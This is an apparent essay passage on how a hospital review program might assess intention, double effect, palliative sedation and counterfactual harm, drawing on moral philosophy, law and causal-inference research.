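Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on Jenny's mental states, especially on what she believed would happen. Judgements of blame and punishment depended both on her mental states and on whether she had caused a burn.

In another experiment, a runner called Smith sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. The rival is unharmed in one version, but in the other he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. Participants were more lenient towards Smith when the rival died, although Smith had done and intended the same thing in both versions. Cushman suggests that people use two processes. In one, they start from an act and examine the mind behind it, and in the other,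 they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. When people attribute the death to the hazelnuts, the second process seems to lead them to blame Smith less.

These results are weaker evidence against Thomson than they first appear. Participants treated the agent's mind as central to whether an act was permissible, but they were judging acts that someone had already performed, and Scanlon expects people to criticise the agent's reasoning in that situation. The experiments also did not compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and belief, the factor that mattered most, is closer to foresight than to intention. The wording of rating questions matters for designers because a program trained on people's ratings of blame will learn to rate doctors harshly when their patients die, and one trained on ratings of wrongness should do so less.

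The problem of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named in the 1970s, is whether blame *should* depend on outcomes. Suppose two equally careful doctors sedate similar patients at the same 5% risk, and one patient dies early. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the doctors deserve the same amount, but the one whose patient died is far more likely to face an investigation. Nagel thought we could not simply give up either the idea that blame depends on control or the idea that it depends on outcomes. Some of the difference in how the doctors are treated is reasonable, because a death can be evidence of carelessness. But once reviewers know exactly what each doctor knew and did, the death adds no further evidence of carelessness. A review program should therefore assess the decision before it displays the outcome, and let the outcome affect other things, such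 as what the hospital owes the family.

### The clinician, the designer and the plan

A program could represent the clinician's intention, its designers' intention, or only the aim built into the recommended plan, without attributing that aim to anyone. The clinician's intention is the one that bears on blame, so it belongs in a review.

A designer does not necessarily intend what users do with the program. Finnis points out that legislators who let patients refuse treatment know that some will refuse in order to die, but do not intend this. Similarly, a designer who includes deep sedation among the options does not intend every misuse of it. A hospital's purposes can still be objectionable, but the program does not need a variable for them. The hospital should publish its reasons for choosing the values, so that staff and patients can challenge them.

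The plan's aim is the most useful of the three for recommendations. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) answers Thomson by distinguishing types of act from particular performances of them, and says she misunderstands how intention figures in double effect. In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Nye (2013) also keeps a distinction between means and side effects but denies that what we may do depends on our own intentions. A program could follow this approach by checking how the treatment is supposed to work. Titrated sedation does not depend on the patient's death to relieve pain, whoever gives it, but the lethal dose does if her death is what ends the pain.

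The program has to assess how the plan is supposed to work, not what later happens. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, describes a bomber who destroys a munitions depot to shorten a war, foreseeing that children nearby will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. If the rule about means applied to the actual chain of causes, the raid would be impermissible because the deaths had led to the surrender in a way the bomber hadn't planned, but it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. Similarly, if a patient's early death ended pain that sedation had failed to relieve, that would not show that the doctor had planned to use her death.

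The thesis *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* similarly splits the doctrine into two, one part about the moral worth of the agent and the other about the permissibility of the act. Roughley would go further and drop intention from both. He argues that what people are responsible for depends on how probable they thought each result was, and that we can evaluate their attitudes separately. A hospital that agreed with him would ask doctors what risks they expected but would not need to ask what they intended.

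### Palliative sedation in law and guidelines

Law and clinical guidance rely on intention more openly than most philosophers now do. *The Double Life of Double Effect* (McIntyre 2004) describes the opinions in *Vacco v. Quill*, the 1997 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. The majority distinguished acting *because of* a result from acting *in spite of* it. They compared a doctor whose drugs may hasten death with General Eisenhower, who knew that many soldiers would die on the Normandy beaches but whose purpose was to liberate Europe. Justice Stevens agreed with the judgment but not with this reasoning. He wrote that a doctor who prescribes a lethal drug may also want only to ease suffering and respect the patient's wishes. The majority replied that the two kinds of doctor need not differ in intention in every case, because a state is not omniscient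 and may act on a reasonable general distinction.

That reply describes how the law works in practice. Since nobody can observe a doctor's intention, courts and regulators infer it from what the doctor did:

- *The drug.* In 1992 an English jury convicted Nigel Cox, a consultant, of attempted murder for injecting a patient in severe pain with potassium chloride. The drug stops the heart and does not relieve pain, so it was hard to believe that he was aiming only at relief.
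- *The dose.* European guidance recommends the lowest dose that relieves the suffering. A large dose is weak evidence by itself, because patients who have taken opioids or sedatives for weeks may need amounts that would kill someone else.
- *The titration.* A doctor who raises the dose in steps and records the patient's distress each time leaves a record that fits the aim of comfort. One who doubles the dose of a calm patient does not.

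All three are in the patient's record, so a program can check them. Doctors seem to recognise the same signs. *The Medical Exception to the Prohibition of Killing* reports that Dutch doctors feel very differently about ending a life with muscle relaxants than about risking a shorter life by giving more morphine. The law also treats the two differently, because pain relief counts as normal medical care, while euthanasia has special requirements for consultation and reporting.

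Double effect does less to justify sedation than doctors often suppose. McIntyre points out that doctors may not relieve the pain of kidney stones or childbirth with a drug they expect to be fatal, even if they intend only relief. The risk is justified for a dying patient because she is close to death, is suffering badly, has no safer option and consents. A program that checked only the doctor's intention would miss these other reasons.

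### Whether sedation shortens life

The argument about intended and foreseen deaths would matter less if sedation did not cause deaths, and most of the evidence suggests that it seldom does. The studies in Cochrane's review found no significant difference in survival. In one of the larger comparisons, Marco Maltoni and colleagues reported in 2009 that 267 sedated Italian hospice patients lived for a median of 12 days, compared with 9 days for 251 similar patients who were not sedated. Isseki Maeda and colleagues followed 1,827 Japanese patients with advanced cancer, of whom 269 received continuous deep sedation. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found almost the same risk of death in both (a ratio of 1.01). Neither study was randomised, and sedation could have shortened a few patients' lives without noticeably changing the averages. But a doctor who expects sedation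 to hasten death is probably wrong in most cases. A program that displayed these results might discourage doctors from sedating a patient in order to hasten her death, or from leaving her in pain for fear of hastening it.

The results apply mainly to people who are already close to death. If doctors deeply sedate someone who might have lived for weeks and also withhold food and fluids, dehydration can kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock that double effect, applied consistently, would forbid this combination, because doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment with the intention of hastening death. Supporters of the combination can instead rely on the patient's right to refuse food and fluids, which does not depend on what her doctor intends. A form for palliative sedation should therefore record the decisions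 about the sedative and about fluids separately, with the patient's consent to each, because a program cannot determine from a single "sedation" box which justification applies.

### When users learn which purpose passes

Many hospitals would probably handle intention by adding a required "purpose of sedation" field to a form. Doctors would soon learn that "relief of suffering" passes and "to hasten death" does not. In the seventeenth century, Pascal accused the Jesuits of a similar trick. Roughley explains that it let a person make almost any act permissible by directing the intention towards something innocent. With a form, a doctor only has to select a different entry and can leave the intention unchanged.

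American doctors have worked under this kind of rule. In 1991 Timothy Quill published an account of prescribing barbiturates to a cancer patient who had told him that she might one day use them to kill herself. The state disciplinary board decided not to charge him, partly because the drug was a legitimate treatment for her insomnia. Lawyers later challenged New York's ban on assisted suicide in his name. Their brief, which McIntyre quotes, argued that the law allowed doctors to bring about death "while maintaining plausible deniability".

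Doctors are more candid when their answers have no consequences for them. Dutch researchers who promised confidentiality found that in about 8,100 cases in 1990, doctors had given drugs for pain or symptoms at least partly to shorten life. Finnis, who opposes legal euthanasia, uses the survey to show how much the totals depend on stated purposes. The official figure for euthanasia was about 2% of deaths. Adding every case in which a doctor acted, or withheld treatment, mainly to end life raises the figure to about 8%, and including cases in which this was only part of the purpose raises it to over 20%.

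A required declaration would give a hospital much worse data than that survey. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 sedations (an invented figure) the doctor partly hopes for an early death, and that 60 of these doctors say so when the form is new, so the program flags their plans. A year later, doctors know what causes a flag, and only five of the 100 admit to this hope. Flags have fallen by 92%, and the hospital may report a great improvement although no patient has received different treatment. The program now flags only the five most honest doctors, who are perhaps the least worrying.

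It would be better to hold doctors to the stopping point in their plans. The program can compare it with the infusion pump's log and the nurses' notes, and request an explanation if the dose rises after the patient is comfortable. A dishonest doctor can still write an acceptable plan, but has to follow it to avoid being questioned, so the patient gets the treatment a good doctor would have given. The hospital can keep an optional field for doctors who want to discuss mixed motives with a colleague, as long as the entry doesn't block the treatment or go straight to a disciplinary committee.

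## Can an intended harm be told apart from a foreseen one?

Anyone who thinks a doctor's intention matters needs a way to decide which effects count as the doctor's ends and means. But a means can be described broadly or narrowly, and a narrow enough description leaves out almost any harm. This is called the closeness problem, and because of it a double-effect checker has already failed once to reject the lethal dose.

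### Potholers and bombers

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) gives the standard example. A fat man is leading a party of potholers out of a cave when he gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising, and the others will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. Suppose they say they don't intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot finds this ridiculous and expects defenders of double effect to reject it. But she asks what makes his death close enough to the explosion to count as part of the aim. After all, the others would escape even if he somehow landed outside alive.

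Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* gives a more careful version. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and expects the same number of civilians to die. To find out what each intends, we can ask whether he would still have bombed if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs we change at the same time.

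| Other beliefs that change | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| None | Still bombs | Still bombs |
| Everything he could infer, including that the factory would survive | Calls off the raid | Calls off the raid |
| Only beliefs about what the deaths would lead to | Calls off the raid | Still bombs |

Only the last version distinguishes between the two men. That version is built into structural causal models, where changing a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

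Bennett then argues that even this version fails when the bomber's plan is described more precisely. The terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only long enough for the enemy to believe they are dead and surrender. If they came back to life afterward, his plan would still have worked. So, strictly speaking, he intends the bodies to be inoperative for a while and merely foresees that the people will be dead.

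The same argument applies to the lethal dose. The doctor needs the woman with cancer to feel nothing for about ten days, the time she would otherwise have spent in pain. If she woke on the eleventh day, cured, the doctor would be delighted. On the strict test, the doctor intends ten days of unconsciousness and only foresees her death, so the test permits the act that double effect is best known for forbidding.

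Bennett considers a reply by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that someone who has never separated two effects in thought intends them together. On this view, an ordinary bomber who thinks only of killing people does intend their deaths. But Bennett points out that the bomber can separate the effects as soon as the distinction occurs to him, perhaps because someone asks him the test question. This is a problem for a hospital form that asks whether the plan would still have worked if the patient had survived, because the question might give the doctor the thought that makes the death unintended.

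The problem extends beyond whether a death was intended. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man follows instructions to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The man argues that he intended to kill a mammal, and that the victim's being human was irrelevant to his plan.

### Crushing the skull and removing the womb

The medical version is over a century old. A woman in labour will die unless the surgeon performs a craniotomy, crushing the skull of the child stuck in her birth canal. Another pregnant woman has cancer of the womb and will die unless the surgeon performs a hysterectomy, removing the womb and killing the fetus. Traditional Catholic writers forbid the craniotomy but permit the hysterectomy, because they hold that the surgeon intends the child's death in the first case and only foresees it in the second.

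Foot reports that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that in the craniotomy, too, the child's death is not strictly a means to saving the mother. The surgeon needs only to narrow the child's head, and the operation would still succeed if the child miraculously survived. Bennett agrees, and argues that a ban on intentional killing forbids neither operation while a ban on all killing forbids both. He therefore finds no coherent way to condemn only the craniotomy.

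### Treating close effects as one

The obvious fix is to count an effect as intended if it is close enough to what a person strictly intends. According to *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics* (Sharifzadeh, 2022), Elizabeth Anscombe counted a bad effect as intended if it follows immediately and with very high probability. In her version of the cave case, the potholers can either use explosives or move a rock that will crush the man, and she sees no significant difference between the two.

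This rule covers the craniotomy, but Sharifzadeh objects that it covers the hysterectomy too. The rule also works poorly for medicine in general, because many ordinary side effects are quick and nearly certain. For example, a doctor who gives a drug that always causes nausea within minutes does not intend the nausea.

Some writers say instead that crushing the skull is the same action as killing the child. Bennett accepts that this may be true but denies that it settles what the surgeon intends. When a man pulls a trigger and kills his wife, the pulling and the killing may be one action, even if he meant to pull the trigger but not to kill her.

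The Catholic philosopher Joseph Boyle instead accepts the strict reading and concludes that both operations can be permissible. Don Marquis objects that the strict reading also permits pushing the man off the bridge in front of the trolley, because his body would stop it whether or not he died. Sharifzadeh thinks Boyle can answer that the child is endangering the mother, while the man on the bridge is endangering nobody. That difference is real, but it concerns who poses a threat, so a program could use it without knowing what anyone intends.

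The strict reading is equally permissive in self-defence. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes followers of Aquinas who hold that someone can fire a flame-thrower at an attacker at close range while intending only to incapacitate him, though foreseeing that he will die.

Defenders of double effect recognize that this objection is serious. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) tries to answer it but grants that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

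### Quinn's proposal

In 1989 Warren Quinn tried to do without closeness by asking how the agent involves the victim, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. In what he called *direct agency*, the agent deliberately involves someone in something to achieve a purpose through that involvement, and the person is harmed as a result. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but only by a greater benefit than other ways of causing the same harm would need.

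The proposal handles the earlier cases well. The terror bomber uses the civilians, so it no longer matters whether he needs them dead or only motionless. The potholers plan to do something to the fat man. The surgeon in the craniotomy plans to do something to the child, whereas the plan in the hysterectomy concerns the womb.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, reply with a much less sinister case. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam listening, so he tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives there and a drunk driver kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result, but Jack did not aim at anything like Sam's death.

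Quinn could add that the harm must come from the very aspect of the involvement that served the purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, and the drive was incidental. But the terror bomber's purpose requires only that the civilians *seem* dead, so their actual deaths would be incidental too. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs an account of how close the harm must be to what the agent strictly intends. Requiring that the agent foresaw the harm would deal with Jack's case but would not help with medicine.

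The distinction is hard to draw in medicine because doctors nearly always act on the patient they might harm. Sharifzadeh reports Marquis's objection that a doctor who gives morphine for pain, expecting it to hasten death, involves the patient just as directly as one who performs euthanasia. Titrated sedation would likewise count as direct agency whenever a patient is among the unlucky 5%. Quinn's definition applies only where the agent violates someone's rights, so sedation that the patient has requested may be exempt, but then a lethal dose she had requested might be too. Both exemptions depend on consent, which a hospital can record directly.

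### What a program could observe

Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* describes intention by its role in planning. Someone who intends a result works out how to achieve it, rules out plans that would conflict with it, and directs their efforts toward it until they succeed. Bratman applied these criteria to the two bombers and found that only the terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians and has a reason to reject a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate them.

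| Mark of intention | A doctor who intends an early death | What a program could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reasoning about means | Works out what dose would be fatal | Very little, unless the doctor uses the program to do it |
| Rules out conflicting plans | Rejects precautions that would prevent the death | Declined or cancelled orders, such as extra monitoring |
| Guides effort | Raises the dose if the patient is comfortable but still alive | The infusion pump's log, compared with the nurses' notes |

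The best evidence that someone intends a harm is the effort they make to bring it about. Cancelling an order for monitoring is ambiguous, since a good doctor may not want alarms to disturb a dying woman. It is much harder to find an innocent reason for raising the dose of a patient who is already comfortable. Foot makes a similar point about a driver who steers a tram towards one man instead of five. If the man finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not hit him with a crowbar, because he did not intend the man's death.

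Emotional reactions are less reliable evidence of intention. Bennett points out that the tactical bomber may also be glad to hear that many civilians have died, because their deaths are evidence that he hit the factory. Similarly, a nurse who sees a doctor relieved after a patient's death cannot infer that the doctor intended it.

Bennett doubts that a willingness to try again makes a moral difference when both bombers are certain to kill. A program can still use that willingness as evidence of intent when the harm is uncertain. Under titrated sedation, most patients live long enough for the log to record what the doctor does next, but a single lethal injection doesn't allow this.

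However, Bratman's marks do not solve the closeness problem. By all three marks, the potholers intended to clear the hole but not to kill the fat man. If he survived the explosion, they would leave the cave. They would not look for another way to kill him, reject a plan that spared him or care whether he was alive.

### A causal model of the bomber and the loop

In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people. If the agent pulls the lever, the trolley hits a man on the side track and his body stops it. Without him, the trolley would follow the loop and still kill the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite John Mikhail's finding that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible here than in the ordinary version.

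Their definition of intention depends on whether an alternative would be at least as good for the agent if it produced the same effect. Suppose the terror bomber values surrender at 100 points, loses 10 over the deaths, which he regrets, and loses 1 for the effort of the raid, so bombing scores 89. In the loop case, suppose each death subtracts 1 point and pulling the lever subtracts 0.1, so pulling it scores −1.1. We then recalculate the score of doing nothing, assuming that the civilians die anyway in the first case and the man dies anyway in the second.

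| Case and causal diagram | Act | Doing nothing, if the death happens anyway | Death intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber: raid → deaths → surrender | 89 | 90 | Yes |
| Bomber: raid → bodies lie still → surrender, and raid → deaths | 89 | −10 | No |
| Bomber: raid → deaths → bodies lie still → surrender | 89 | 90 | Yes |
| Loop: lever → death → trolley stops | −1.1 | −1 | Yes |
| Loop: lever → trolley hits man → trolley stops, and trolley hits man → death | −1.1 | −6 | No |

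The numbers are invented, but the two verdicts on the loop are Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own. They depend on whether the modeller gives "the trolley hits the man" a variable separate from "the man dies". In the bomber case, the verdict also depends on the arrows. Adding a variable for "the bodies lie still" changes the verdict only if the modeller draws it as an effect of the bombs and not of the deaths. The raid and the bomber's values are the same in all three diagrams. In the diagram where the deaths are a separate effect, the terror bomber gets the same verdict on the deaths as the tactical bomber.

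Adding a variable to the model can also add an intention. In another example, a student values both good grades and the job they lead to, and either would be reason enough to study. By their definition, she intends only to get good grades. If the modeller adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, the student also intends to get the job.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They suggest using a single variable for the collision and the death if the agent cannot imagine one without the other. This restates Harman's reply as a diagram and has the same weakness. A doctor who knows in detail how a drug acts on the body can imagine one effect without another where a layman could not, so she would intend fewer harms than a layman who gave the same injection.

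### Deleting the victim

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic-based test deletes the people and objects in the bad effect, so it does not depend on separating the collision from the death. Without the civilians, the terror raid demoralises nobody, and without the man on the loop, the trolley reaches the five, so harming them was a means in both cases. Most supporters of double effect would want these verdicts. Describing the deaths as "bodies lying still" does not change the verdicts, because the test removes the people themselves.

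The same feature produces the wrong answer when the victim is an obstacle. If we delete the fat man from the cave, the exit is clear and everyone escapes. Under the test, his death is therefore not a means, and the potholers may blow him up. The craniotomy is also permissible under the test, because the mother would survive if no child were stuck in her birth canal. Quinn thought it easier to justify harming someone to remove an obstacle than to exploit their presence, so this pattern has some moral basis. But few people who accept double effect would think that it makes the dynamite permissible.

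The test also fails, as it did for sedation, when the good and bad effects fall on the same person, because deleting the patient deletes the benefit to her too. If a surgeon removes a cancerous womb from a woman who is not pregnant, the program wrongly classifies her infertility as the means of saving her life.

A programmer could delete only the infertility and leave the woman in place, as HERA does. That gives the right answer here, but it brings back the closeness problem, because the programmer could also delete a bombed civilian's death and keep the motionless body. The verdict then depends on how the programmer divides up the facts, but the alternative of deleting whole people gives bad results in medicine.

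### Knobe's chairman

A hospital might avoid these puzzles by asking people whether a harm was intended and training a program on their answers. This is risky because people's answers can depend on whether a side effect is good or bad, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. In an experiment published in 2003, Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. Half read that the programme would also harm the environment, and half read that it would help the environment. In both versions, the chairman says he does not care about the environment at all. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, about an army lieutenant whose order puts soldiers in or out of danger, the corresponding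 figures were 77% and 30%.

The chairman has the same aim and the same indifference in both versions. Researchers disagree about why people answer so differently:

- Knobe himself concluded that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action.
- Others think people want to blame the chairman, and that this distorts their judgement of his mind.
- Some think people are choosing their words to convey blame. To say that he did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse.
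- Edouard Machery suggested that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepted to get the profit, and regard costs as intentional. In his version, a man who wants a large smoothie learns that it costs a dollar more than it used to. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though nothing immoral has happened.

The smoothie case is good evidence that blame is not the whole explanation. Wording also matters. Far fewer people agree that it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment than agree that he harmed it *intentionally*, so part of the effect may come from the word "intentionally".

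People's judgments about whether a harm was intended can depend on whether they think it was justified. Whatever the explanation, a program that checks double effect should not copy those judgments, because its verdicts would then be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. People may want to say that he intended the workman's death, though they would call it a side effect if he had been saving five lives. The causal structure is the same in both cases, and the wildflower case is worse because a flower is not worth a man's life. A double-effect program already covers that difference with its proportionality condition. Copying people's answers would be reasonable only in a program meant to predict how a family or a jury will describe what a doctor did.

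### Which clinical cases are clear enough

Verdicts depend on the diagram, so a hospital can test them by redrawing it. For each treatment, clinicians could draw every version they consider medically reasonable, and let the program distinguish intended from foreseen harm only where all the versions give the same verdict.

A death during dangerous surgery is easy to classify as foreseen rather than intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that removes a brain tumour from a patient who is certain to die without the operation and will probably die during it. If the patient dies, the death defeats the purpose of the operation, so adding a variable to the model will not turn it into a means. The surgeon still chooses to expose the patient to a risk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the program should record that choice separately.

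An early death under titrated sedation also passes the test. The drug relieves the woman's pain while she is alive, and however finely the clinicians divide up the steps, none of them depends on her death. By contrast, a plan to raise the dose until her breathing stops ends only when the harm occurs. A doctor could claim to be aiming at stopped breathing and not at death, but a hospital can rule that the two count as one. Settling the question of closeness by rule is acceptable here because no clinician has a medical reason to want a patient's breathing to stop for good.

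The lowered consciousness that comes with sedation does not pass the test, because it may be the means of relief or a by-product, depending on the drug and the plan, and clinicians disagree about whether it is a harm at all. The craniotomy case also fails, because stipulating that crushing the skull counts as killing would adopt one side of the dispute.

The lethal dose is the most uncomfortable case. In a causal diagram, clinicians could reasonably draw the patient's relief as a result of her death or as a direct effect of the drug, and the verdict depends on which they draw. Bennett advises people who condemn the craniotomy to find a reason that does not depend on what the surgeon intends. Similarly, a hospital that wants to rule out the lethal dose should forbid it by drug and dose, which the program can read from the order.

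## Can a system know what would have happened otherwise?

Programs that measure harm against a default action need to know what would have happened otherwise, such as how long a patient would have lived without a drug, or at least need an estimate of how many patients a treatment leaves worse off. A hospital can forbid a drug by rule, but it cannot find out these facts that way. Randomised trials are the best evidence about treatments, but even a perfect trial supplies only part of the information.

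### One outcome per patient

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance and record what happens to each patient. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, so the difference between their recovery rates is a good estimate of the treatment's average effect. But the same patient can't be both treated and left untreated, so no patient's record shows what would have happened otherwise.

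Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, discuss a trial in which 49% of treated patients recover and 21% of untreated patients do. Suppose that *h* patients in every 100 would recover only if left untreated. These are the patients the treatment harms. The two recovery rates then fix everything else:

| | Would recover untreated | Would not recover untreated | Total |
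|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | 21 − *h* | 28 + *h* | 49 |
| Does not recover if treated | *h* | 51 − *h* | 51 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so *h*, the number of patients harmed, is between 0 and 21. The treatment therefore rescues between 28 and 49 patients, always 28 more than it harms. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because how each patient would have fared in the other group would still be unknown. The range narrows to a single value only if everyone or no one recovers in one of the groups, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

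A wide range can still be informative. Suppose a patient in this trial got the treatment and died, and her family asks whether she would have lived without it. At most 21 of the 51 treated patients who did not recover would have recovered without treatment, so the probability is no higher than 41%. That is too low for a court that asks whether the treatment more likely than not caused the death. The range is also narrow when bad outcomes are rare. For illustration, suppose five in 100 sedated patients and three in 100 unsedated patients died within a day. Sedation would then have hastened at least two of the five deaths in the sedated group, and at most all five.

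Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, explain why the range might matter to a patient. In their example, 10% of patients die with or without a drug. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, they think everyone would take it in the first case, but people whose pain is bearable would be afraid to take it in the second. A critic can reply, as with the earlier two treatments with equal survival rates, that each patient's chances are the same in both cases.

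Researchers can narrow the range in two ways. They can group patients by a measured characteristic that predicts how they respond, calculate the range within each group and average the results. Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) reports that Nathan Kallus and others have had some success with this when there are only two possible outcomes. Researchers can also make an assumption about the missing outcomes, such as that the treatment never harms anyone, or that patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the other. No trial can test such an assumption directly, and assuming that the treatment never harms anyone presupposes the answer.

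### What patients' own choices add

Mueller and Pearl learn more than they could from a trial alone by combining it with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. They conclude that the drug, which has the same average effect in both sexes, kills some men but no women.

In the survey, 70 of every 100 men take the drug and 49 of those 70 recover. Of the 30 who avoid it, 21 recover. The trial implies that if all 100 took the drug, 49 would recover. The men who choose it already account for all 49, so none of the 30 avoiders would recover on it. By the same subtraction, none of the 70 choosers would recover without it.

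| Patients, by own choice | Number | Would recover if treated | Would recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70 | 49 | 0 |
| Men who avoid it | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Women who choose the drug | 70 | 19 | 0 |
| Women who avoid it | 30 | 30 | 21 |

The drug would kill 21 in every 100 men, all of whom would have chosen not to take it. It would harm no women, because every woman who would recover untreated would also recover on the drug.

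The reasoning is valid, but the numbers are very unusual. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that they imply patients are remarkably good at avoiding the option that would certainly kill them. Dawid and Senn keep the same trial but use a hypothetical survey with less tidy results, in which 20 of the 70 patients who choose the treatment and 10 of the 30 who avoid it recover. The share of patients harmed is then between 0 and 12%.

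The subtraction also works only if the trial and the survey cover the same kind of patient. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that trials recruit selectively and that taking part can change how people respond. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, an arthritis study whose two parts had nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two parts differed at the start, and even those who took the same drug had different outcomes, so a trial and a market survey probably won't match either.

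### The case for using only what can be observed

Dawid and Senn think doctors should ignore the unseen outcomes and give whichever treatment has the higher recovery rate among similar patients. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, doctors should avoid interventionist harm, which occurs when the chosen treatment has a lower expected utility for similar patients than another treatment, and a trial can measure that difference.

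Their main argument is that any other rule leads to more deaths. Suppose a program treats only if the benefit is more than three times the harm, which is equivalent to a harm penalty with λ = 2. For the men in the table, 49 is less than 3 × 21, so the program treats none of them, and 21 in every 100 recover instead of 49. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, reach the same general conclusion and add that nobody could check whether such a policy had worked. A hospital cannot count how many of the patients who died of treatment would have lived without it.

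Whether a treatment helps on average may carry over from a trial to a ward even if the exact recovery rates do not, and the bounds on harm depend on the exact rates. Drug companies rely on a similar distinction when they test whether two versions of a drug reach the blood in the same amount. They often give both versions to young, healthy volunteers, then apply the result to frail, elderly patients. They expect the ratio between the versions to be the same in both groups, but not the amounts.

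Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether "do no harm" ever meant avoiding counterfactual harm. If two treatments have equal recovery rates, a doctor who prescribes either one meets the standard of care, even though some of her patients would have done better on the other. She has not imposed undue risks on them, which is what medical ethics ordinarily asks doctors to avoid.

In their 2024 rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud refute Mueller and Pearl's reply that only a counterfactual analysis could have detected the danger to men. A hospital can ask each man which option he would choose and use his answer like any other fact about him. Among avoiders, 70% recover untreated and none recover on the drug, so the average effect in that group is harmful. The hospital should therefore treat only the choosers, and 70 of every 100 men will recover. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, the counterfactual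 method can establish from the same data that a treatment harms someone exactly when the average effect is harmful overall or, if a survey is available, among the choosers or the avoiders.

That settles the dispute about detecting harm, but not what to do when harm is possible and unproven. A defender of the penalty who has only the trial data might still refuse a treatment that could be killing 21 of every 100 patients. But patients who want to live have good reason to take it, as they did with the earlier treatment that cured 80% of patients and killed 20%, because this one raises their chance of recovery from 21% to 49%.

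### Deciding with a range

A program that penalises harm still has to choose when the harm can only be estimated as a range. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang give harming a patient more weight than failing to save one. According to Sarvet and Stensrud, the three deal with the uncertainty by picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight.

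In the original trial with λ = 2, treating 100 patients scores 49 − 2*h* and leaving them untreated scores 21. Treatment is ahead by 28 points if *h* is 0 and behind by 14 if *h* is 21. The regret method selects treatment, because treating could lose at most 14 points relative to not treating, while not treating could lose 28 relative to treating. A program that maximised the worst possible score would not select treatment, because it could score as little as 7, compared with 21 for no treatment. Both rules are cautious and use the same data and λ. Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing between them is one more subjective decision, which a program based on average effects doesn't require.

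Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that the range is often good enough. Treatment beats no treatment whenever λ × *h* is less than the average gain of 28, so a program needs only an upper limit on *h*. In Dawid and Senn's less tidy survey that limit is 12, so treatment is better for any λ below 28/12, or about 2.33. At λ = 2, the program can recommend treatment without knowing how many patients the treatment harms. This is a good reply because Dawid and Senn offered that survey to show that the extra data do not help.

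Watson and Beckers also invent a harder survey to compare different assumptions:

| Evidence and assumptions | Patients harmed per 100 | Treatment is certain to win if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 21 | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 0 to 16 | 1.75 |
| The same, if treatment lowers no type of patient's chance of recovery | 0 to 11.5 | 2.44 |
| The same, if treatment never harms anyone | 0 | No limit |

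The third row contains their new assumption, that no type of patient has worse odds with the treatment than without it, though an individual may still be unlucky on it. Researchers can partly test this assumption because, if it holds, the overall recovery rate in the survey must lie between the two rates in the trial. The survey's rate of 42% does, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it.

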